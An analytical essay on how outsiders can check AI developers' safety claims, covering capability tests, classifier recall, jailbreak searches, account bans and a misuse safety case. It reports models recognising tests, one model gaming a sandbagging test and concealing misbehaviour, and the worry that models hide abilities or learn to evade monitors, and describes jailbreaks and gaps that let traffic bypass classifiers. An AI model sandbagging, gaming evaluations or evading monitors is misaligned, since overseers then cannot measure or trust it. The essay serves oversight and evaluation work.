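A shortage of hard tasks, like cheating, can lead evaluators to rely on the developer's information. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not get one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set an upper bound by testing alone. It judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, and a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported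 that view.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own. Reviewing a developer's scores is closer to auditing records than to testing capabilities. METR's researchers do not expect an easy return to the older method. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

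Readers can easily read too much into such an evaluation. METR stated in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit that summary.

### A model that hides an ability and a model that lacks it

Some questions would remain even with better tasks and more time. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish that a hidden property is absent. A model that has the property and conceals it during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had it.

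A little probability makes the argument clearer. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model is hiding an ability, and every test comes back clean:

odds of hiding after the tests = odds before × P(clean record if hiding) ÷ P(clean record if lacking)

If the model hides perfectly, the two probabilities are equal, and no number of test runs changes the odds. But a model that gave itself away in 1% of runs, independently each time, would get through 500 runs undetected only about 0.7% of the time.

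METR's reasoning about GPT-5 relied on this kind of clumsiness. METR accepted that a sufficiently capable model could undermine its tests, but thought that faking the results strategically and without detection was probably well beyond current models. However, nobody can measure how often a model slips up if it has never been caught. Detection is also imperfect. The monitor METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

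Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if either of two things is true: an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or the evidence is of a kind that does not support the step from what was observed to what is claimed. A fragile claim may still be true. Their complaint is that people treat it as better supported than it is. They sort claims as follows:

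| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? | Does it need evidence from inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or lack of robustness stays within a limit | Yes | No |
| The model has a capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model is not deceptive | No | Yes |

An inability argument depends on the claim that a model lacks a capability, but the table has no row for that claim. Elsewhere, Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for "narrow capability bounds", but they list "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that such tests cannot support.

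The two statements are compatible if they apply to claims of different breadth. "The model scored below 20% on this virology test, with this harness" is a narrow claim. The argument about hiding doesn't affect it, because it describes only what happened. "The model could not help anyone cause a catastrophe" also covers methods that nobody tried and circumstances in which the model might behave differently. For misuse, the main worry is a model that does badly only when it recognises a test, since a criminal using it normally would get its full ability.

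Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, such as results from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They cite research in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also propose altering parts of the internal activity to see which matter, and comparing the model before and after safety training.

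They admit that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap and that a developer could train a model to pass a probe, so they want several kinds of evidence to agree. The methods also require the weights or something close to them, which independent evaluators seldom get. An outsider would therefore need more cooperation from the developer to rule out hidden capabilities than to run a test.

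### Evidence of underperformance and test recognition

Recent evaluations have found little evidence that models deliberately underperform on capability tests, but much clearer evidence that they recognise when they are being tested. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. In one run, it correctly identified which METR task it was working on.

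Apollo tested GPT-5.5 more directly, in a scenario where the model understood that high scores might block its deployment or lead the developer to remove its knowledge. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost every question correctly, including 99.6% of one set. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the samples from the comparison versions. The scores are reassuring about the model's behaviour in that test, but they are weaker evidence of how it would behave in a situation it took to be real.

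According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, but in about 70% of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about what the test measured. Those wrong guesses protected the result, and a model that guessed better might have succeeded in gaming the test.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 mentioned being evaluated less often in the runs where it acted covertly. The GPT-5 system card presented this as some evidence that the model behaved better when it suspected a test, but Apollo later withdrew that reading and said the correlation was not clear evidence of this. The UK AI Security Institute has begun to study the question separately. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage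 safety research and whether they could distinguish a test from real use.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught the model to evade detection. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine whether such a model behaves better or has learned to evade detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

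### Wording a capability claim

Some of this dependence matters less if evaluators claim no more than their tests support. OpenAI's guidance separates three kinds of claim. A capability claim is that "System A can complete tasks of type X" under a setup designed to draw out its strongest credible performance. A comparison claim is that one system does better than another under the same setup. A safeguard claim is that "System A's safeguards are sufficient for the relevant model behavior or elicited attack".

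OpenAI is more cautious about low scores than about evidence that a model can do something. If a model's performance is still improving when the evaluator runs out of budget, OpenAI wants the evaluator to report the result as a lower bound. In one set of cyberattack tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

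An argument that a model cannot do something needs an upper bound on the model's capability, so a score from a curve that is still rising cannot support it. A curve that had levelled off would be better evidence, although a new harness could start it rising again. There is also a statistical limit on what a run of failures can rule out.

A safeguard claim depends on which attacker the evaluator assumes. OpenAI says that evaluators should test a claim about expert misuse with the strongest credible attack, carried out from start to finish within a stated budget, and that their report should describe the safeguard settings tested. The developer can still choose the test questions. For example, experts at the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked across a whole set of malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had supplied the requests. OpenAI's wording also does not cover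 operational claims, such as how quickly staff reviewed flagged accounts last month.

The guidance also asks outside evaluators to run OpenAI's models through Codex at a minimum, and OpenAI advises them on how to get the best performance. Evaluators have good reason to try their own methods too, though the advice may well help. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon was under an hour with the Codex harness and about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's own, although METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks.

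## How well classifiers work on real traffic

Anthropic and OpenAI treat some of their models as capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, so they cannot rely on an inability argument for those models. They rely heavily on classifiers instead. A developer who says that its classifiers work could mean any of four things:

1. They resist skilled attackers.
2. They catch most real misuse.
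3. They rarely block honest users.
4. They run on every product and for every customer.

A classifier can succeed in one respect and fail in another. For example, even an excellent filter does nothing about traffic that never reaches it. An outsider's chances of checking each claim depend on their access.

| Claim | With neither an account nor special access | With an ordinary account | With access granted by the developer |
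|---|---|---|---|
| Resists skilled attackers | Other people's published results | Can attack it, but may lose the account; a success counts for much more than a failure | Can attack it faster, with knowledge of its design |
| Catches most real misuse | Only the cases that the developer publishes | Only the results for their own test prompts | Can search the logs, but most misses will stay hidden |
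| Rarely blocks honest users | Complaints and other people's tests | A good estimate for their own harmless prompts, if blocks are visible | Can review a sample of real blocked requests |
| Runs everywhere | The developer's word | Spot checks on the products they can buy | Can inspect settings and traffic counts, if the developer's list of routes is complete |

### Counting the misses

The hardest of these to check is whether a classifier catches most real misuse, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day:

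- harmful requests caught = 100 × 0.9 = 90
- harmful requests missed = 100 − 90 = 10
- harmless requests flagged = 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged requests is harmful. At one minute per request, reviewers would need almost 1,700 hours to check one day's flags.

The ten misses are among 99.9 million unflagged requests. If the developer reads a random 100,000 of those each day, it will find an average of 0.01 misses a day, or about one every 100 days. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, it would have to read about 26 million of that day's unflagged requests.

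A clean sample would prove very little. As with a run of failed capability tests, the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of checks, so finding nothing in 100,000 requests leaves room for a harmful share of 3 in 100,000. That is about 3,000 misses a day. Even if reviewers correctly identified all 90 of the harmful requests that the classifier caught, the sample would be compatible with a recall as low as

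90 ÷ (90 + 3,000) ≈ 3%

The calculation is the same for an auditor with complete logs as for the developer. It also depends on reviewers recognising a harmful request on sight. In biology they often can't, because, as Anthropic notes, sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

A developer can do better than random sampling by running a stronger model over old traffic and reading what it flags. Anthropic did this for the 133 million contractor exchanges that had bypassed its biological classifiers. According to Constantin, Claude Sonnet 5 checked every human turn and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. Employees read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly worrying misuse, but a handful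 of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

Reading those 62 was far more useful than reading 62 at random. But the result is limited by Sonnet 5's recall on this traffic, which is hard to measure for the same reason.

Reports of misuse also leave out any attackers the company didn't detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some biological misuse. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable was on general sale for only about two months of that period.

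### What the companies publish

Developers cannot measure recall directly on live traffic, so they test classifiers on prompts and answers they have already labelled as harmful or harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from such tests for both stages of the company's biology filter. A fast classifier first checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model, called the monitor, checks whether the text contains dangerous help.

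The first stage caught 96.0% of the biology-related conversations in its test. The monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a harder test, which included jailbreaks that had worked before, examples an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and borderline cases. Because the monitor checks only what the first stage passes on, the two stages together cannot catch more of any set of texts than the weaker stage would alone.

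The monitor may catch more or less than 83.8% of real misuse, because most real attempts may be easier to spot than these examples, while a skilled attacker may come up with something harder. OpenAI also reports that 64.7% of the monitor's flags were correct, a measure called precision. Precision depends on how common harmful content is, and whoever builds a test set decides how much to include. In the example of 100 million requests, precision is about 0.09%, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless request in a thousand.

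These results come from OpenAI's tests of the same filter for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI did no additional testing of the filter for GPT-5, even though the answers it had to classify now came from a different model.

Anthropic's published figures for Fable are mostly about attacks and blocks. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of early customer sessions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) covers a cyber classifier added later that month. In September, Anthropic compared Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers with those of other models but gave no rates in its summary.

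| Classifier | Published result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5, biology topic classifier (August 2025) | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision | Test set |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, biology monitor (August 2025) | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision | Test set of hard cases |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, all classifiers (June 2026) | Triggered in under 5% of sessions | Live traffic |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, cyber (June 2026) | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Red-team hours |
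| Anthropic, Fable 5, cyber (June 2026) | No compliance with single harmful requests, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Outside partner's test set |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, new cyber classifier (June 2026) | Blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases | Not specified |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, biology (August 2026) | About 85% fewer blocks | Company testing across its products |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1, cyber (September 2026) | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but likelier to trigger than Opus 5's safeguards | Not specified |

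None of Anthropic's results in the table measures recall on real misuse. This matters most for the August change to the biology classifier. Anthropic reported an 85% drop in blocks but gave no figure for harmful requests, saying only that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research with both beneficial and dangerous uses. The drop might consist entirely of harmless questions, but readers can't tell whether recall stayed the same or fell by a few points.

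### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Testing whether safeguards resist attack requires a clear statement of what they are supposed to stop. Under the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the developer first sets out its requirements, including which harms and which kinds of attacker the safeguards must handle. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans how to reassess them after release. Finally, it argues that the evidence and the plan are enough.

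OpenAI claimed that with GPT-5's safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". Several outside groups then looked for ways around the safeguards.

Participants on a public platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports of jailbreaks, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the reports and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two contained no harmful content. If those 60 were a random sample, up to about a dozen of the 277 could have got past the monitor. OpenAI also hired 19 testers with PhDs in biology, who reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours. Three of these contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a biological weapon, though it said the monitor would have blocked them too.

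FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours trying to get past the safeguards. It found a possible way past the monitoring, but this made the answers much worse. It found nothing that evaded every layer of safeguards and still produced high-quality answers. The UK AI Security Institute then found a jailbreak that evaded every layer. The institute had much better access than FAR.AI, including to the monitor's design, its reasoning and OpenAI's biological content policy. OpenAI was patching the weakness when it published the system card.

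If FAR.AI had been the last to test GPT-5, the safeguards would have looked stronger than they were, through no fault of FAR.AI's. A failed search shows only that the testers found nothing with the access and time they had. As with capability tests, one success is enough to refute the claim that no attack gets through.

But a successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily refute every safety claim. OpenAI said that anyone developing this jailbreak in practice would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account. That may well be true, but the defence now depends on account monitoring, which outsiders have to check in other ways.

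A little arithmetic shows how much a failed search is worth. Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cyber safeguards in more than 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Suppose testers find them at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then

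e^(−1,000r)

This falls to 5% when r is about 0.003, or one discovery every 334 hours. The bounty can therefore rule out only faster rates with 95% confidence. At a rate of one every 334 hours, ten people would have about a 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in one 40-hour week.

The real odds could be better or worse. Attackers may be less skilled than bug bounty participants, and they risk losing their accounts, but they may also be more patient or already know a promising technique. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that governments, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming before launch, which would lower the upper bound. But Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

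Who searches for jailbreaks matters at least as much as how long they search. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi concluded from Anthropic's August report that the institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources, and doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what is possible. Some of this advantage may come from direct access to classifier scores, which Anthropic has given to government testers. Ordinary users see only whether a request got through.

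### Deciding what counts as a failure

A jailbreak settles the matter only if everyone agrees that it succeeded. In June 2026, an AI researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after its own refusals, and that separate classifiers still guarded against the most dangerous uses. To settle the dispute with an ordinary account, someone would have to ask for truly dangerous help, which most researchers should not do, and judge whether the answer was any good, which most are unable to do.

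Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code.

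The researchers had shown that something got past the classifiers, but Anthropic denied that the classifiers needed to stop it. For Fable 5, Anthropic had deliberately set the cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It called these requests a safety margin and argued that the Amazon technique had got only requests of this kind through. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

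To make such arguments easier to settle, Anthropic proposed a five-level scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The same jailbreak can therefore become less severe without any change to the model. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

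That is a sensible way to rank risks, but it makes claims about severity harder to check than claims about blocking. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out jailbreaks at lower levels. An outsider who found one would need to test the same task on rival models to know whether it contradicted Anthropic's claim. Because the scale is published, the outsider would at least have definite criteria to argue from.

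### Measuring blocks on honest users

False positives are much easier to study from outside because anyone with an account can write harmless requests and count how many are blocked. A small test published by seconds0 put 120 exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43, including 11 of the 15 virology questions and all 15 from high-school biology, but no computer security questions were blocked. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so the questions themselves were not the problem.

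If all 15 independent attempts are blocked, the true block rate for questions of that type is above 82% with 95% confidence, so even 15 questions can be enough to show that most such questions are blocked. Anthropic aimed its August update partly at educational questions like these, so getting a current figure would require repeating the test.

The exam result is compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because most customers don't ask biology exam questions. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the share of all sessions that a classifier interrupts is roughly the maximum share of harmless sessions that it interrupts. A developer can therefore put an upper limit on its false-positive rate by counting blocks, without deciding which were mistakes. There is no similarly simple way to bound recall, the share of harmful sessions that the classifier catches. An outsider who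 doubts the company's count of blocks would still need its logs to check it.

Classifiers also interfere with independent tests of a model's ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's safeguards lowered its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. The 56% score reflects what the public can use but understates the model's capability, which is closer to 93%.

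Outsiders can count only the blocks they can see. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard against some work on building AI models, and users were not told when their requests triggered it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. It explained its original choice in a passage quoted by Willison (2026): "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". It said it had been able to ship a hidden one faster, with very few false positives. Users could not check that rate, because a request that triggered the safeguard looked like one the model had handled badly.

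### Traffic that bypasses the classifiers

All these tests cover only requests that reach a classifier. OpenAI stated that its system-level protections covered 100% of the production traffic of GPT-5's main reasoning model and the smaller "mini" version. A customer can spot-check that by sending the same test prompt through the app and the API. But "production traffic" may leave out other ways of reaching a model. Anthropic's eleven-month gap affected contractors, so a statement about customers' traffic could have been true throughout.

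No one could have found that gap using an ordinary account, and developers can overlook such gaps too. Constantin reported that Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

A few contractors also exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which for about two weeks gave access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, with no biological classifiers blocking requests. Commenting on both cases, thezvi remarked that someone who claimed to have got around the classifiers might well have had access that the classifiers didn't cover, instead of finding a jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist.

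Outside reviewers have done little to fill this gap. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers the August report's section on misaligned models but not the one on biological weapons. The review was based on the report alone. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the whole report, but had not done so when the report came out.

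OpenAI lists the "system reliability" of each stage of its biology filter as above 99.9%. If that is the share of requests on which the stage runs properly, technical failures could still affect as many as 100,000 requests a day on a service that receives 100 million.

Other exceptions are deliberate. Approved cybersecurity organisations got Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes recently expanded verification programmes for both groups. OpenAI planned a narrower exemption for GPT-5, under which vetted life scientists would get detailed answers on research with both good and bad uses, but the filter would still block help with weapons. These exemptions help defenders and vaccine researchers, who need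 the same knowledge that attackers want. For exempt customers, though, a classifier's recall no longer measures the protection against misuse, so an outsider would have to examine how the company vets them and whether they keep their accounts secure.

Privacy terms limit what anyone can check afterwards. Some of OpenAI's API customers have zero-data-retention agreements. OpenAI screens the model's answers to them for biological and chemical risk but does not keep the answers, so if the filter misses something, neither OpenAI nor an auditor can find it later. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic requires all traffic to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, partly so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. It deletes the data after that in almost all cases.

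Thirty days of transcripts is enough to investigate a new jailbreak but not a fault that goes unnoticed for most of a year. Anthropic could search all eleven months of contractor traffic because it still had the raw transcripts. If a similar fault had affected customers for eleven months under the 30-day rule, roughly the first ten months of evidence would have been deleted before anyone looked.

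## Monitoring and account enforcement

One jailbreak got past every layer of GPT-5's biology filter. OpenAI responded that anyone developing it in practice would eventually have lost their account. To judge such a claim, an outsider needs to know what the company does after a classifier flags a conversation.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how the company handles threats of violence. People read flagged conversations in context, because software can detect a worrying phrase without identifying what the user meant. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it on for a more detailed review, or decide that the user broke the rules. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI refers some cases to the police.

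When Anthropic suspects that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban the account if the person doesn't provide it.

Each step should leave a record, but the public sees very few of them:

| Step | Record it should leave | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Time, account, and the text that triggered the flag | Nothing |
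| Triage | Decision to dismiss or escalate | Nothing |
| Human review | Reviewer's notes and the rule applied | Nothing |
| Linking of accounts | The accounts, and the evidence that one person controls them | A few examples in threat reports |
| Warning, suspension or ban | Notice to the user, with date and reason | Total bans |
| Appeal | User's message and the outcome | Sometimes, total appeals and reversals |
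| Referral to police | The report, or the reasons for not sending one | Little, unless the case reaches the news |

When a company reports a user to another organization, that organization has its own record of the report. For example, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. NCMEC could confirm that number from its own records. Nobody outside the company can confirm the number of flags it dismissed. A user whose flag was wrongly dismissed also has no reason to complain, whereas a wrongly banned user might.

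### What a ban count leaves out

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025), and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The total rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and then to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

That last increase, nearly eightfold, could reflect more misuse, better detection, stricter rules, or offenders who each open more accounts. The totals also mix very different offences. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists both repeated violations of the usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. The totals count accounts rather than people, and one organization can use thousands of accounts. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot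 had used a network of 5,380 fraudulent ones.

The appeal figures are just as hard to interpret. About 4% of appeals succeeded in late 2024, compared with 11% in early 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become more willing to correct them.

An invented example shows how little a total can mean. Two services each ban 1,000 accounts in a month. The first has 1,100 offenders with one account each, catches 1,000 of them, and none of those return. The second has 5,000 offenders and catches only 100, but bans each of those ten times because they keep coming back. At the end of the month, the first service has 100 active offenders and the second has 5,000:

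active offenders = offenders never caught + banned offenders who returned

A ban count doesn't measure what share of misuse a company catches or how many banned users return. The first is as hard to measure as a classifier's recall, and a company can count returning users only when it recognises them. Studying the banned accounts more closely doesn't solve this. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but its safeguards and investigators had found all of them. Attackers who avoided detection may behave quite differently.

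### A safety case for safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could combine evidence about filters, bans and repairs into one argument. The team included researchers from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute. In their example, the developer's model could help with large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the model is incapable of helping. It has to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold.

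The evidence comes mainly from two tests. In the main evaluation, a red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds time to their score instead of banning them. A separate ban evaluation estimates how much time to add by having other testers look for ways around the identity checks that keep banned users out.

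The table sets out the argument's claims. "Conservative" means that any error should make the risk look higher than it is.

| Claim | Evidence in the example | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| C0: The assistant does not raise the risk above T | C1, C2 and C3 together | Only the claims beneath it |
| C1: The only serious route to harm is helping novices in one particular way | Experts' reading of capability tests | Can rerun the tests on an unguarded version; the list of routes is a judgment |
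| C2: Risk stays below T if the safeguards and policies stay in force | The C2 claims below | Only the claims beneath it |
| C2.1: The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | A written policy | Can read the policy; needs company records to see whether staff follow it |
| C2.2: The evaluations do not underestimate risk over the next month | The C2.2 claims below | Only the claims beneath it |
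| C2.2.1: The main evaluation is conservative | The four claims below | Only the claims beneath it |
| C2.2.1.2: The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgment | Other experts can judge the requests if they may see them |
| C2.2.1.3: The test safeguards are a conservative proxy for the deployed ones | A list of the differences | Needs the settings of both systems |
| C2.2.1.4: The red team is at least as capable and motivated as novice attackers | Hiring and pay terms | Can run another red team; needs company data to assess the original |
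| C2.2.1.5: The model behaves in the test as it does in service | Arguments that deception and sabotage are unlikely | Can test behaviour, but cannot exclude a hidden difference |
| C2.2.2: The estimated cost of bans is conservative | The ban evaluation and expert judgment | Can try test accounts with permission; needs company data on real bans |
| C2.2.3: The risk model is conservative | Expert judgment | Can redo the arithmetic, but not confirm the inputs |
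| C2.2.4: The model also covers a sudden collapse of the safeguards | Simulations and expert judgment | Can rerun the simulations with other inputs |
| C2.3: The estimated risk is below T | The results and the threshold | Needs both from the developer |
| C3: The safeguards stay in place and effective | Written commitments, and a judgment that no outsider is likely to remove them | Can test on particular days; needs company data for the time between |

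C1 covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. But the biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved trained researchers, some at state institutions. A developer with such users would need a separate argument about them.

C2.2.1.3 depends on how attackers work. The imaginary developer retrains its models every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. During the test, it also retrains them after every three answered requests. The paper treats this change as conservative because experts judge that a novice could not benefit from more than three answers a day.

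If that judgment is wrong, the test overstates how well the safeguards work. An attacker who could use 30 answers in a day would get all 30 from the deployed system before the next patch, while the test system would have started patching after three. The developer also has to know about a jailbreak before it can patch it. After deployment, it learns of jailbreaks from its classifiers, from the internet, and from people who sell or report them. Criminals would keep their successful answers secret instead of submitting each one for grading as testers do.

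The safety case summary lists both patching and bans under C2.2.2. To test patching separately, the developer could make several variations of a known jailbreak and give each to a different tester. With permission, an outsider could run the same experiment on the live service to learn whether a patch stops close variations of an attack or only its exact wording. The experiment would not show how many jailbreaks the developer never hears about.

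C3 has the weakest evidence. It consists of promises and a judgment about people outside the company, but one of Anthropic's own settings caused its eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms. Checking C3 requires a record of changes to every way of accessing the model.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works best against slow attacks. If someone can cause serious harm after a few requests, the developer may not have time to respond.

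### How much two unknown numbers matter

The safety case uses an "uplift model" to convert delay into risk. For a given version of the assistant, the expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards change p(t) through this equation:

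p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker with an unguarded model makes Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take r/Q. Safeguards add a delay of E(r). The attacker has the same chance of success, but later, and some attackers will have given up by then. The uplift is R for the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each lasting 180 days, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Without AI, an attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. With an unguarded model, the chance rises linearly from zero to 10% on day 180. An attacker can use three answers a day, and getting past the filters adds a third of a day per answer. The developer's threshold is an uplift of $150 million a year.

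Now add bans. The attacker gets an average of b requests answered before each ban, and needs k days to obtain a new account. Each answer therefore costs an average of k/b days of waiting. Compared with using an unguarded model, the work takes longer by a factor of

m = 1 + 3 × (1/3 + k/b) = 2 + 3k/b

and the annual uplift, in millions of dollars, is 1,000/m − 10. The table changes only b and k:

| Answered requests before a ban (b) | Days to get a new account (k) | Slowdown (m) | Annual uplift |
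|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8 | $115 million |
| 50 | 10 | 2.6 | $375 million |
| 5 | 1 | 2.6 | $375 million |
| 50 | 1 | 2.06 | $475 million |

With the figures in the first row, an attacker spends 135 of the 180 days waiting for new accounts, and the developer can release the model. If either figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the uplift more than triples and exceeds the threshold. If both are wrong, the uplift rises by only another $100 million, because one error is enough to leave the bans with little effect on the attacker's speed. With no bans at all, the uplift would be $490 million.

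An outsider who can't check b or k therefore can't tell whether this developer is well within its limit or at three times the limit. The range also depends on the success curve. If the chance of success rose with the square of the time spent, the same four rows would run from about $6 million to $226 million.

Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and urge caution where the result depends heavily on its details. The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A ban might frighten some people into giving up, which would make the true risk lower than the model's estimate.

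With the developer's permission, outsiders could narrow the range by misusing test accounts in realistic ways, counting the answers they got before each ban, and timing how long it took to register again. But they could not lawfully use stolen identities or payment cards, so experts would have to estimate how much those speed up registering again. The company's records show real offenders returning after a ban only when the company noticed.

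### Threat reports as evidence

Developers' threat reports, which describe misuse that the companies found and stopped, contain some evidence about how quickly banned users return. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts that already existed, so k is close to zero for an attacker with replacement accounts ready.

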